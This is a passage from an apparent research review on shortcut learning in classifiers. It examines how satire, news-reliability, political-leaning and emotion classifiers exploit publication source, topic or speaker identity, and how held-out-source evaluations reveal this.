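The probe gives little support to the claim that the ordinary network had learned to recognise publications. It identified the publication of 55.7% of the articles, while always choosing *Süddeutsche Zeitung* would have been right for 53.9%. Most of this small gain could come from the satire label itself, since labelling all regular news *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and all satire *Der Postillon* is right for 55.4% of the corpus. That rule's F1 is only 39.5, however, so the probe's 49.3 does indicate some further information about the source. The adversarial network's publication F1 was also 39.5, about what one could achieve by knowing only whether each article was satirical.

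Text usually contains much more information about its source. In *Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning* (Stöckl, 2018), a simple linear classifier identified the publisher of German news articles with 98.4% accuracy, even though Stöckl had removed author names and publishers' marks. His sources included a news agency and a press-release service, which are probably easier to tell apart than McHardy and colleagues' four newspapers, but the gap between 98.4% and 55.7% is still large.

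A network can score low on this probe and still exploit the source, because it only has to recognise the satirical sites and doesn't need to tell *Die Zeit* from *Der Spiegel*. Recognising one satirical site is enough to come fairly close to the published results. A rule that marks an article as satire only if it comes from *Der Postillon* has 100% precision, 52.5% recall and an F1 of 68.9 on the whole corpus. The ordinary network had 99.0% precision, 50.1% recall and an F1 of 66.5, and the network with $\lambda = 0.2$ had almost identical scores.

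This resemblance may be a coincidence. Recall for each satirical site would show whether it is, but McHardy and colleagues report only the total. If both networks did mainly detect *Der Postillon*, the adversary changed what the network attended to without making it any better at recognising satire. That would be unsurprising at $\lambda = 0.2$, because gradient reversal does little to remove cues that the publication classifier doesn't use. *Der Postillon* makes up only 1.5% of the corpus, so the publication classifier could ignore it with little loss of accuracy, and it predicted *Süddeutsche Zeitung* 98.2% of the time.

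The study's main limitation is its random split. Every publication could appear in both the training and test data, so the experiment couldn't show that the ordinary network fails on unfamiliar publications or that the adversarial one does better. McHardy and colleagues present poor generalisation only as a hypothesis. Two later papers incorrectly describe the study as testing across sources. Rogoz, Găman and Ionescu (2021), in *SaRoCo*, write that they follow McHardy and colleagues in using separate sources for training and testing. Ionescu and Chifu (2021), in *FreSaDa*, cite the German study as earlier work on satire detection across sources.

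The corpus made a better test possible, because one of its 11 satirical sources is the satire section of *Die Welt*, an ordinary newspaper. Adding the newspaper's regular articles to the test set would have given the researchers a publication with both labels. A detector that relied on the newspaper's general style would then have mistaken many of those articles for satire.

### Satire from unfamiliar publications

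Stöckl tried a held-out-group test a few months before McHardy and colleagues published their study. His corpus had about 64,000 German articles. On a random split, a linear classifier wrongly flagged 11 of 11,892 regular articles and missed 42 of 882 satirical ones, for an F1 of 96.9%. When he removed one newspaper, the *Kleine Zeitung*, and one satirical site, *Die Tagespresse*, from the training data and tested on those two, F1 fell to 76.3%.

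The two F1 scores aren't directly comparable, because satire made up 7% of the first test set and 25% of the second, and precision is easier to achieve when satire is common. Recall fell from 95% to 75%, and the share of regular articles flagged as satire rose from 0.1% to about 7%. If satire had still made up 7% of the articles, these error rates would have given an F1 of about 55%, so the reported drop understates the problem. However, both unfamiliar outlets are Austrian, and differences in national vocabulary may explain some of the errors.

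The rise in false alarms illustrates why a fair test needs unfamiliar outlets, both satirical and regular. Yang and colleagues had put each satirical website in only one of the training, validation and test sets to keep the task from becoming "news site classification". McHardy and colleagues noticed that Yang's team had not done the same for regular news. A classifier could therefore learn to recognise a few major news outlets and call everything else satire. It would do well on new satirical sites and fail only on unfamiliar newspapers. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* describes a similar precaution for satire, with training articles from *The Onion* and *The Spoof* and test articles from many other sites, and states that McHardy and colleagues' criticism therefore doesn't apply. However, testing on unfamiliar satirical sites alone can't rule out this shortcut.

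Ionescu and Chifu used their French corpus of 11,570 articles from four websites to train classifiers on one satirical and one regular site and test them on another of each. With only one site per label, the training data did not distinguish satire from the site's style. A linear classifier using features from CamemBERT, a French language model, nevertheless labelled 96.5% of the test articles correctly, and one using short sequences of characters labelled 91.2% correctly. Labelling by source can therefore produce a detector that works on at least one new pair of publications.

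It is less clear that these classifiers detect satire. In the character-based classifier, the names of weekdays and months were among the strongest evidence for regular news, while words for "editorial office" and "report" counted towards satire. These patterns may reflect habits that satirical sites share, such as vague dates, rather than what makes an article satirical. A classifier that relies on such habits would work on many new sites but could fail on a satirical piece that gives an exact date. On headlines alone, the two classifiers were right only 67% and 74% of the time.

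The French test was also slightly easier than a test on wholly new sites. Ionescu and Chifu couldn't find a third French satirical site with enough articles, so they chose their classifiers' settings using other articles from the two test sites. They also gave the classifiers unlabelled articles from those sites, by adding each text's similarity to them as extra features, which raised accuracy to 97.5% and 93.3%. They believe the improvement confirms that satire is easier to detect when training and test articles come from the same publications, but they didn't run a random split, which would have measured the difference directly.

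Rogoz and colleagues used different sources for training, validation and testing in a Romanian corpus of 55,608 articles. They took satirical and regular articles from the same period and on the same subjects. They also replaced the names of people, places and organisations with a placeholder, because some satirical sites tend to mock politicians from one party or give them nicknames. A Romanian version of BERT reached 82.4% accuracy on the validation outlets and 73.0% on the test outlets. It correctly classified 93% of the regular test articles but only 53% of the satirical ones.

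Rogoz and colleagues compared this with the performance of ten Romanian readers on 200 headlines. The readers were right 87% of the time and BERT 68%, so the headlines clearly contained information that the model had missed. But the corpus, like the French one, has no random-split result for comparison, and unfamiliar sources may not be the only reason for the low scores. Removing names makes the task harder. The researchers also trained BERT with a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, about 200 times smaller than is common for such models, so it may not have learned enough.

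Some recent work does not separate sources when dividing its data. In *WISE* (2026), Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury compared ten language models on a slightly different task, distinguishing satire from fake news. They used 20,000 Reddit post titles from the Fakeddit collection and divided them at random, with equal shares of each label but without regard to source. MiniLM, a small model, was the most accurate, at 87.6%.

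That is a risky choice for this collection. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) list Fakeddit's labels as belonging to whole sources, not individual posts. They found that logistic regression on words did as well as BERT on the two-label version (86.9% compared with 86.4%). One of the most heavily weighted words was "psbattle", a tag for photo-editing contests. Half of the fake news in *WISE* comes from a category called "manipulated content", where such contest posts would belong. Some of the 87.6% could therefore come from recognising a forum, and a test on unseen forums would show how much.

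### Unseen outlets in other news tasks

Researchers have compared familiar and unfamiliar outlets more thoroughly for other labels. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020) predicts whether American news articles lean left, centre or right. Zhou and colleagues predicted whether an article comes from a reliable or unreliable website. *FrenchNews-7* (Sobhy, 2026) labels articles from French news outlets by section, such as politics or sport.

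| Task | Classifier | Accuracy, familiar outlets | Accuracy, unseen outlets | Most common answer, unseen outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satire (Stöckl) | Linear | 99.6% | 88.2% | 74.8% |
| Reliability (Zhou and colleagues) | RoBERTa | 96.9% | 80.4% | 50.0% |
| Political leaning (Baly and colleagues) | BERT | 79.8% | 36.8% | 41.7% |
| News section (Sobhy) | CamemBERT | 86.0% | 79.9% | 14.3% |

Baly and colleagues' comparison is the cleanest because they used the same 1,200 test articles, from 12 outlets, in both conditions, so test difficulty can't explain the result. When the training data excluded other articles from these outlets, BERT's accuracy was 43 points lower than when it included them, and lower than if BERT had always given the most common answer. Baly and colleagues had already deleted the names of authors and outlets, but a separate BERT model could still identify which of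 73 outlets an article came from 80% of the time. They trained each model only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a 43-point difference is unlikely to be chance.

The labels come from AllSides, a website that rates the political leaning of individual articles as well as outlets. Only 1,080 of the 34,737 articles (3%) had a different rating from their outlet, so the outlet is almost a nested attribute even when people judge each article separately. The usual practice of giving every article its outlet's label would have been right for 97% of this collection. Even with accurate labels, a classifier can therefore learn to recognize the outlet instead of the political leaning.

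Baly and colleagues also tested whether gradient reversal helps with unseen outlets, a question McHardy and colleagues had left open. Gradient reversal raised BERT's accuracy from 36.8% to 46.2% and a smaller recurrent network's from 32.3% to 40.6%. These gains support McHardy and colleagues' hypothesis in a related task, but the benefit is limited. BERT was less than 5 points more accurate than always choosing the most common answer, and the smaller network was still slightly less accurate than that baseline.

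A second method did better. Before training BERT to predict political leaning, Baly and colleagues trained it on sets of three articles about the same topic:

- an anchor article $a$, for instance a left-leaning article from one outlet
- a positive example $p$ with the same leaning from a different outlet
- a negative example $n$ with a different leaning from the anchor's own outlet.

With $D$ for the distance between two articles' features, training minimises

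$$\max\bigl(D(a,p) - D(a,n) + \epsilon,\; 0\bigr).$$

The loss is zero only when the article with the same leaning, $p$, is closer to the anchor than the article from the same outlet, $n$, by at least the margin $\epsilon$. If $p$ is at distance 5, $n$ is at distance 3 and the margin is 1, the loss is 3, and training pulls $p$ closer to the anchor and pushes $n$ away. A network that groups articles by outlet has a high loss. Accuracy on unseen outlets rose to 51.4%.

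The method depends on the rare articles that depart from their outlet's usual leaning, because each set of three must include two articles from the same outlet with different labels. A satire corpus labelled by source has no such pairs. Adding a few hundred satirical pieces from ordinary newspapers, or serious pieces from satirical sites, would make the method possible and might help more than adding thousands more articles from *The Onion*.

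Information about an outlet can also help a classifier. Baly and colleagues predicted an article's leaning from the Twitter profiles of its outlet's followers, without using the article at all. This was 62.7% accurate on unseen outlets, and combining the profiles with the improved article features raised accuracy to 72.0%. Unlike house style, a description of an outlet's readers can mean much the same for a new outlet as for one in the training data. The profiles help predict the label, but a classifier that relied on them alone would misclassify an article that departs from its outlet's usual position.

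Zhou and colleagues show how much the result can depend on which outlets a researcher holds out. They used a large news collection that labels articles by the rating of the whole website, so an accurate *Daily Mail* report about a lawsuit counts as unreliable. Across five tests with different websites held out, RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, had an average accuracy of 80.4%, but its results ranged from below 60% to over 90%. Single comparisons, such as Stöckl's or the French one, could therefore have turned out quite differently with other publications.

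To explain the variation, Zhou and colleagues compared each test website with its nearest neighbours in the training data. For the ten websites with the highest accuracy, the nearest training website with the opposite label was on average about 12 times as far away as the nearest with the same label. For the ten with the lowest accuracy, the ratio was about 6. They conclude that classifiers do better on websites that resemble training websites with the same label. This is plausible, but they measured distance using RoBERTa's own features after training, so websites that it classifies correctly would tend to lie near others with the same label in any case.

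Zhou and colleagues also shuffled the labels, so that each website was arbitrarily marked "reliable" or "unreliable". On a random split, RoBERTa still reached 95.0%, compared with 96.9% for the real labels, which it could only do by memorising each website's label. They conclude that the models bypass the real task, but this slightly overstates the result. A network that can memorise arbitrary labels may still learn something more general from meaningful ones, and the 80.4% on unseen websites is well above the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment shows that a random split of this collection is almost useless for measuring whether a classifier can recognise unreliable news, since RoBERTa scores only about 2 points lower when the labels are meaningless.

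More powerful classifiers tend to lose more on unseen outlets. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, logistic regression lost 10 points and RoBERTa 15 when given only titles, and RoBERTa lost 17 when given the full article. In Baly and colleagues' tests, BERT lost 43 points and the smaller network 34. The more powerful classifier was still more accurate on unseen outlets in both studies, so these losses aren't a reason to prefer a weaker model. But they mean that gains on a random split overstate progress on the task.

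Deleting obvious giveaways like "dpo" doesn't stop a classifier from relying on the publication source. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined a popular fake-news corpus in which every real article comes from the news agency Reuters and the fake ones come from other sites. A linear classifier had an F1 of 0.994. After Verma removed the agency's name and duplicate articles, the F1 was still 0.981. Also deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights lowered it only to 0.926. The remaining evidence was spread over many small differences between agency reports and web articles, such as the use of "said" or image credits.

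Verma then tested classifiers on new subjects, measuring how well they ranked fake articles above real ones on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best linear classifier's score fell from 0.9995 on familiar subjects to 0.9475 on new ones. DistilBERT scored slightly higher on familiar subjects but fell by 0.129 on new ones, more than twice as much. Reuters wrote the real articles in both the training and test data, so this doesn't test the classifiers on unseen outlets. When Verma applied them to a separate collection of fact-checked political statements, they did little better than chance. These statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for the articles, so their length and form could explain much of the failure.

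Splitting the data by date cannot replace splitting it by outlet. Verma found almost no loss in performance when testing on later articles from the same corpus, and Zhou and colleagues saw no clear decline over the 12 months after their training data ended. An outlet's style changes slowly, so a shortcut based on it can keep working for years on the same outlets.

In Sobhy's French corpus, by contrast, the outlet is a crossed attribute. Its 13 outlets publish in nearly all of the same seven sections, so knowing the outlet barely helps predict the label. Average F1 over the seven sections fell only from 0.847 to 0.799 on four unseen outlets. *Le Monde* supplied 38% of the training articles, but reducing its share to that of the next largest outlet barely changed the F1 on unseen outlets, which was then 0.802. Business news caused many of the errors. The classifier found only 52% of the articles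 that the unseen outlets had filed under economy. A person who read 40 of these articles without seeing the outlet or label did little better, choosing economy for 55%. Outlets apparently differ in what they file under economy, and a classifier can't learn a new outlet's conventions from other outlets' articles.

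## Topic and emotion in written text

A text's topic is usually a crossed attribute, because people can feel more than one way about a funeral, an exam or a dog. But some feelings about a topic are much more common than others, and the way researchers collect texts can strengthen the link between topic and emotion. Topic is also a harder case than product category or publication, because the topic is often the reason for the emotion.

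### Collecting emotional texts

Researchers seldom collect emotional texts by random sampling, because most emotions would be too rare in the sample. Bostan and Klinger (2018) compared 14 corpora in *An Analysis of Annotated Corpora for Emotion Classification in Text* and found several alternatives. One is to search for tweets with an emotion word as a hashtag and use the hashtag as the label. The Twitter Emotion Corpus has 21,051 such tweets. Its creators considered the hashtags about as reliable as human annotators, according to *Emotion Recognition under Consideration of the Emotion Component Process Model* (2021).

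Other corpora start from a topic or a forum. The SSEC tweets come from a search for hashtags about atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and abortion, and annotators later labeled their emotions. The APPReddit posts come from Reddit forums where people mostly discuss troubles, such as "offmychest". For the ISEAR corpus, psychologists named an emotion and asked people to describe an event that had caused it. People asked for a sad event may well describe a death, so this method can link death to sadness more closely than everyday writing does.

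In *Donate or Create?*, Bagdon, Combs and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on social media posts. One group wrote new posts about an event that had caused a given emotion, and another shared real posts for a given emotion. The events in the new posts were more typical of the emotion and 0.34 points more intense on a five-point scale. A third group shared their latest posts, whatever the emotion. Joy was the strongest emotion in 79% of these and fear in 2%.

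Collecting equal numbers of texts for each emotion also changes what a topic indicates about emotion. Suppose dogs appear in 6% of frightening events and 2% of joyful ones. If a corpus has equal numbers of both, a text about a dog is three times as likely to express fear as joy. With the proportions in the third group's posts, it would be 13 times as likely to express joy as fear (79 × 2 against 2 × 6).

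### Training with one topic left out

In *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification*, Wegge and Klinger (2023) studied six corpora: ISEAR, SSEC, APPReddit, a collection of fairy tales, and two newer collections of event descriptions, enISEAR and crowd-enVENT. Five have emotion labels. APPReddit, enISEAR and crowd-enVENT have labels for appraisals, which are a person's evaluations of an event, such as whether they caused it or could control it.

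None of the corpora had suitable topic labels for this comparison, so Wegge and Klinger used an automatic method that groups texts with similar meanings. It found between 8 and 13 topics per corpus, and they named each topic based on its ten most typical words. In ISEAR the topics were love, exams, death, shame, school, animals, alcohol, accidents, fear and theft. The method left 31% of the ISEAR texts and 62% of the fairy-tale sentences without a topic.

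They measured the link between a topic $t$ and an emotion $e$ by normalised pointwise mutual information,

$$\frac{\log \dfrac{p(t,e)}{p(t)\,p(e)}}{-\log p(t,e)},$$

which is 0 if the two are unrelated, 1 if they always occur together and −1 if they never do. If 600 of 7,000 descriptions were about death, 1,000 were sad and 400 were both, the value would be 0.54. In ISEAR, death was positively associated with sadness, alcohol and animals with disgust, accidents with fear, and exams with joy. The associations in crowd-enVENT were similar but weaker.

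The topics "shame" and "fear" were also associated with the emotions of the same name, but this is hardly evidence of topic bias, because these clusters seem to have formed around words for the emotion itself. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) warns that such words are common in emotion corpora, including crowd-enVENT, and that an experiment on these texts can't show whether a model has recognised an emotion or just its name.

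To test the effect on classifiers, Wegge and Klinger trained RoBERTa once for each topic, leaving that topic out, then tested it on the omitted topic and on the topics it had seen. Since each topic counts towards both scores, differences in difficulty between topics can't explain the gap between the scores. The table gives F1 in percent, including results for two remedies.

| Corpus and label | Seen topics | Unseen topics | Unseen, topic words deleted | Unseen, gradient reversal |
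|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISEAR, emotion | 68 | 59 | 59 | 65 |
| enISEAR, emotion | 74 | 69 | 54 | 68 |
| SSEC, emotion | 47 | 46 | 37 | 23 |
| Fairy tales, emotion | 85 | 84 | 84 | 82 |
| crowd-enVENT, emotion | 55 | 51 | 51 | 54 |
| **Average, emotion** | 66 | 62 | 57 | 58 |
| enISEAR, appraisal | 75 | 70 | 56 | 54 |
| crowd-enVENT, appraisal | 64 | 63 | 61 | 44 |
| APPReddit, appraisal | 68 | 66 | 56 | 56 |
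| **Average, appraisal** | 69 | 66 | 57 | 51 |

The classifiers always did worse on unseen topics, but the gap was large only in ISEAR. Part of the gap may come from unfamiliar words. Leaving out a topic also changes the mix of emotions in the training data. Without the texts about death, for example, the classifier has fewer sad texts to learn from, which may be why it did much worse on every topic in ISEAR, not just on death.

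The test also misses the error that worries Wegge and Klinger most. A classifier that has learned to associate death with sadness will make mistakes on texts about death that aren't sad, and it can learn this association only if death is a *seen* topic. Detecting the error would require scoring texts that fit a topic's usual emotion separately from those that don't.

### Mixed results from removing topic

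Averaged over the five corpora, gradient reversal lowered the score on unseen topics from 62 to 58, although according to the abstract it "mitigates the issue". The gap between seen and unseen topics narrowed by less than one point, and only because scores on seen topics fell slightly more. On ISEAR, the score on unseen topics rose from 59 to 65. The score on seen topics also rose, from 68 to 71, so about half of the improvement may have little to do with unfamiliar topics.

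The average depends heavily on SSEC, where gradient reversal halved the score. Without that corpus, the average on unseen topics would have risen from about 66 to 67. Wegge and Klinger suggest that the SSEC classifier had relied so much on topic that it couldn't find enough other evidence. That is hard to reconcile with the ordinary classifier's loss of only one point on unseen topics. Several SSEC topics are closely related, such as feminism and abortion, so leaving one out may have been a weak test.

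Another explanation is that gradient reversal was badly tuned for some tasks. In ISEAR, enISEAR, crowd-enVENT and the fairy tales, each text has one emotion label, and gradient reversal changed the scores on unseen topics by between −2 and +6 points. In SSEC and all three appraisal tasks, a text can have several labels, and the scores fell by 10 to 23 points. Wegge and Klinger used different loss functions for the two kinds of task but the same $\lambda$ of 0.1 for both, which could have made gradient reversal much stronger in one kind than in the other.

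Deleting topic words was simpler but no better. Wegge and Klinger replaced the ten most typical words of each topic, such as "stole", "thief" and "cash" for theft, with dots. In ISEAR, this removed 100 different words and left the score on unseen topics at 59. In enISEAR, which has only 1,001 texts, removing 130 words lowered the score from 69 to 54.

### When topic is real evidence

Wegge and Klinger's main example is the sentence "I organized the service for my aunt's funeral." They argue that pride fits better than sadness here, but that a classifier may predict sadness if most funerals in its training data are sad. They didn't test this case. The ISEAR dataset has no pride label, and they merged the pride label in crowd-enVENT into a class called "other".

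The label "sadness" might be right. Most people who describe a relative's funeral are probably sad, though this writer may have been proud, sad or both. The event alone doesn't determine what the writer felt. *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises appraisal theory as the view that events cause emotions through the way people interpret them, so the same event can lead to different emotions. The words "I organized" hint at an interpretation, because they show that the writer was responsible for something that had to go well.

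This example uses invented numbers to show how the two kinds of evidence combine. Suppose sadness is 12 times as common as pride when people write about funerals, but 90 times as common in a corpus of events that people recalled on request. Suppose also that "I organized the service" is 20 times as common in proud descriptions of funerals as in sad ones, and "I chose the music" is 5 times as common. The table shows the odds of sadness against pride, so pride is more likely when the number is below 1.

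| What the classifier assumes about funerals | Odds from the topic | With "I organized the service" | With "I chose the music" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true proportions | 12 | 0.6 (pride) | 2.4 (sadness) |
| The proportions in the corpus | 90 | 4.5 (sadness) | 18 (sadness) |
| Nothing, with both emotions equally likely | 1 | 0.05 (pride) | 0.2 (pride) |

The classifier trained on the corpus gets the first sentence wrong because it overestimates how strongly funerals indicate sadness, and the one that ignores the topic gets the second wrong because it doesn't use the link between funerals and sadness at all. The factor of 12 is real evidence about the writer's emotion, while the additional factor of 7.5 comes from the way researchers collected the texts. Removing the topic completely discards both factors. The best remedy would be to correct the odds, which requires an estimate of how often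 people feel sad or proud in the kind of text the classifier will be used on.

Whether topic counts as evidence or a shortcut depends on what the label is meant to record. The wording of "My father died on Tuesday" expresses no emotion. If the label records what the writer felt, the death is good evidence of sadness. If it records the emotion expressed by the wording, a classifier that predicts "sadness" has used a shortcut. ISEAR's labels record what the writer felt, since each writer described an event that had caused a given emotion in them. An event in the text can therefore be a cause of the correct label, and a classifier that can't use it will often have no other evidence.

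The event seems to matter more for some emotions than for others. *Disambiguation of Emotion Annotations by Contextualizing Events in Plausible Narratives* (2025) describes an experiment that placed events in generated backstories and used a classifier to estimate the emotion. For relief and surprise, the classifier gave the emotion a much lower probability when it saw the backstory alone than when it saw the backstory with the event. For other emotions, its estimates depended mainly on the backstory.

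### Do appraisals depend more on topic?

Removing topic information harmed appraisal prediction more than emotion prediction. Wegge and Klinger conclude from this that classifiers have to infer appraisals from the topic because the text offers no other evidence. This is plausible, since the covid topic in crowd-enVENT was associated with events outside anyone's control, and a writer who mentions the pandemic has little reason to add that they couldn't control it.

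The evidence is weaker than it appears from the averages. Two corpora label the same texts for both emotions and appraisals, and deleting topic words lowered scores on unseen topics by about the same amount for each. The drop was 15 points for emotions and 14 for appraisals in enISEAR, and 0 and 2 points in crowd-enVENT. Only gradient reversal had a much larger effect on appraisals than on emotions, and poor tuning could explain that difference because all of the appraisal tasks allow several labels per text. The topics in crowd-enVENT were also less closely associated with appraisals than with emotions.

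In *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) kept the topic fixed and changed the appraisal. They collected 1,000 personal stories, each with the writer's emotions, 22 appraisal ratings and a written explanation of how the writer saw the event. Other people read half of the stories and gave their own answers. For each appraisal, such as whether the writer had been in control, the researchers selected the stories on which writer and reader disagreed. They gave a language model the story with the writer's explanation, then the same story with the reader's, and checked whether its predictions moved in the same direction as the human answers. A model that only associates topics with emotions should make the same prediction both times.

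For negative emotions, the predictions of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.5-9B usually moved in the right direction. Llama 3.1-8B and PsyLLM, a model trained on counselling dialogues, responded much more weakly. Yet all five models had similar F1 scores, between 0.59 and 0.64, when they predicted negative emotions from the story alone. Sun and colleagues suggest that some models reach such scores by association. The weaker models may also have made poor use of the added explanations.

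Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tried to separate emotion from topic and vocabulary. He wrote 96 short scenes without emotion words, covering eight emotions with three topics each. Grief, for example, appears in scenes about bereavement, the end of a career and the end of a relationship. Probes on six Llama and Gemma models separated these scenes almost perfectly from neutral scenes on the same topics, so topic alone can't explain that result. Telling the eight emotions apart was slightly harder than in texts with emotion words. Each combination of emotion and topic had only four scenes, and a probe trained on some of them could learn to recognize grief in one topic but not in general. Testing it on a topic left out of its training would be a stricter check.

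### Moving between emotion corpora

Wegge and Klinger suspect that topic bias is one reason emotion classifiers often do poorly on corpora they weren't trained on. Newer studies confirm that the drop in performance is large but identify several other causes.

Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, trained RoBERTa classifiers on Reddit comments (GoEmotions), film subtitles (XED) and social media posts (BRIGHTER), then tested each on the other two corpora. Across five emotions, classifiers tested on a new corpus lost 55% of the ability to tell texts with an emotion from texts without it, compared with classifiers trained on that corpus.

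Much of the remaining error came from differences in how often each corpus uses a label. Öhman and Koufakou also trained one network with a separate output for each corpus. On the same 2,765 texts, the BRIGHTER output marked 71% as fearful and the GoEmotions output 8%, although they ranked the texts in nearly the same order. A shift calculated only from how common each label was in training halved the excess error in the transfer tests. In the transfer from XED to BRIGHTER, choosing new thresholds raised the average F1 from 0.02 to 0.56, compared with 0.70 for a classifier trained on BRIGHTER. Such a simple correction would not remove a topic shortcut. For surprise, the outputs differed on which texts expressed the emotion at all, which could reflect topic, different instructions to annotators or both.

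A classifier can also seem to generalise poorly because the test texts are harder. Bagdon and colleagues trained RoBERTa on posts that people had written for the study, and its F1 was 0.58 on similar posts and 0.42 on real ones. The real posts were harder to classify from their text, which explains the drop without assuming that RoBERTa had learned to rely on typical events. A classifier trained on real posts did no better on them, at 0.41, and the best language model not trained on either kind of post fell by the same amount, from 0.61 to 0.45. Typical events therefore made the test too easy but did not make the training data less useful.

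*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuned classifiers with language models on ten datasets in five languages. Two fine-tuned classifiers lost 16.3 and 9.5 points of F1, averaged over four emotions, when tested on datasets they had not trained on. Apart from the target dataset itself, the best training data was often the same corpus in another language, which suggests that similar sources and labelling rules matter more than a shared language.

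OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, given instructions but no labelled examples, averaged 0.706, while the better of the two classifiers averaged 0.717 when trained on the target dataset. GPT-6 Luna therefore scored almost as well on average without training examples from which to learn a dataset's particular links between topic and emotion. The main exception was GoEmotions, where GPT-6 Luna scored 0.563 and the fine-tuned classifier scored 0.778. Piccolo and colleagues' version of GoEmotions combines many positive emotions into a single label, "joy", and GPT-6 Luna made most of its errors on texts with that label. The fine-tuned classifier may have learned this labelling convention, which would raise its score on GoEmotions but wouldn't help it recognise joy elsewhere.

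## Speaker identity, stress and scripted speech in emotion recognition

A few seconds of speech are often enough to identify the speaker, and may also reveal whether they are under stress or reading from a script. If any of these properties is correlated with the emotion label in the training data, a classifier could use it as a shortcut. Speaker identity is not correlated with the label in balanced acted databases such as RAVDESS. In medical recordings, however, each speaker usually has a single diagnosis, so a classifier can get the label right by recognising the voice.

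### The 2026 audit of shared speakers

The wav2vec2 classifier that lost 14 points on unfamiliar RAVDESS actors was part of a larger audit. Baah-Mensah and Owusu rebuilt seven emotion classifiers from five published papers and trained each on three acted databases: RAVDESS (24 speakers), the German EMO-DB (10 speakers) and the British SAVEE (4 speakers). They trained each classifier twice per database, once on a random split with speakers shared between the training and test sets, and once with the test speakers held out. In the second case, they used a third group of speakers to decide when to stop training.

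The table gives accuracy with shared speakers, then with held-out speakers. The second column shows whether the developers added altered copies of the clips to the database.

| Classifier | Altered copies | RAVDESS | EMO-DB | SAVEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen wav2vec2 | No | 84.7% → 70.8% | 96.8% → 89.9% | 84.4% → 58.8% |
| Recurrent network with attention | No | 74.2% → 52.1% | 79.0% → 60.0% | 64.4% → 33.0% |
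| Vision transformer on spectrograms | No | 52.4% → 38.5% | 61.7% → 53.4% | 54.9% → 33.1% |
| EmoFormer | Yes | 91.5% → 55.2% | 93.4% → 64.2% | 89.1% → 29.6% |
| Convolutional network | Yes | 84.7% → 36.9% | 92.5% → 54.9% | 88.1% → 25.0% |
| Convolutional network with LSTM | Yes | 83.1% → 41.0% | 91.7% → 55.4% | 84.4% → 24.8% |
| Convolutional network with GRU | Yes | 82.2% → 38.2% | 92.3% → 53.0% | 83.3% → 28.5% |

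Accuracy fell in all 21 comparisons, from a loss of 6.9 points for wav2vec2 on EMO-DB to 63.1 points for the plain convolutional network on SAVEE. A small loss isn't always a good sign. The vision transformer lost only 8 points on EMO-DB, but its initial accuracy was just 62%.

The losses also depend on how hard the task is. When Baah-Mensah and Owusu reduced EMO-DB from seven emotions to four, as two of the original papers had done, the recurrent network lost 7 points instead of 19 and the vision transformer lost 3 instead of 8.

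The audit is strong evidence that random splits overstate how well these classifiers work on new speakers. Baah-Mensah and Owusu also conclude that most of the published performance on acted databases comes from recognising speakers rather than emotions, but their results don't establish that.

### Why a familiar voice is easier to judge

Speaker identity alone does little to predict emotion in these databases. The best rule based only on identity would be right on 25% of the clips in SAVEE and 13% in RAVDESS. *Corpus design*, by CVSSP, the University of Surrey research centre that recorded SAVEE, lists 15 sentences per emotion, and neutral speech accounts for the remaining 30 of each speaker's 120 clips. Always answering "neutral" is therefore right on 25% of the clips for every speaker.

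A classifier can still benefit from being trained on recordings of the same speakers it is tested on. Suppose one actor speaks at an average pitch of 120 hertz when calm and 160 when angry, and a second actor at 160 when calm and 200 when angry. The actor's identity alone doesn't help to predict the emotion, and the best rule based only on pitch is right in three of the four cases. A classifier that uses both identity and pitch is right every time. If a third actor speaks at 200 hertz when calm and 240 when angry, this classifier will probably label both clips angry, giving it an accuracy of 50% on that actor, because it learned how anger changes pitch only for the first two voices.

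Subtracting each actor's average pitch would solve the problem, even for the third actor. Pepino and colleagues tried a similar adjustment on held-out RAVDESS speakers with their 2021 wav2vec2 classifier. Baah-Mensah and Owusu report that its accuracy was 75.7% with the same feature scaling for everyone and 84.3% with separate scaling for each speaker. They treat the higher figure as inflated because it relied on the test speakers' own recordings. But the scaling didn't need their emotion labels, and a real system could do the same after collecting some speech from a new user. The gain of almost 9 points suggests that much of the accuracy this classifier lost on new speakers was due to the lack of a baseline for their normal voices.

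Ihori, Yamane and colleagues (2025), in *Few-shot Personalization via In-Context Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, measured the value of voice-specific cues more directly. They recorded 800 Japanese speakers, each acting seven emotions 50 times while reading texts unrelated to the emotion. They trained a speech-language model on about 640 of these speakers and tested it on 79 others. The model could take a few labelled clips of a new speaker along with the clip to classify.

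Without example clips of the speaker, the model was right 66.4% of the time. One neutral clip raised this to 69.0%, and seven clips, one for each emotion, raised it to 75.7%. Three clips raised it to 71.8% even when none showed the emotion being classified, so the clips helped partly by providing information about how the person generally sounds, not only by giving an example of the right answer.

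Accuracy without examples also varied by speaker, from 37% to 90%, so a test on one or two held-out speakers can be misleading. Voice-specific cues may matter more for some aspects of emotion than for others. *Unsupervised Personalization of an Emotion Recognition System* (2022) reports that speakers differ in how they express valence (how positive or negative they feel), and that this helps explain why classifiers predict valence less well than arousal.

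### Altered copies in the test set

The 9-point gain from seven labelled clips is much smaller than most of the losses in the audit. This may be because Ihori and colleagues' model had already learned from hundreds of voices, or because the audit's two conditions differed in more than their speakers.

Developers often enlarge a small speech database by adding copies of each clip with background noise or a different pitch or speed. Four of the seven classifiers used such copies. In the condition with shared speakers, Baah-Mensah and Owusu followed the original papers and made the copies before splitting the data, so a clip could be in the training set while its copy was in the test set. In the condition with held-out speakers, they altered only the training clips and tested on clean recordings.

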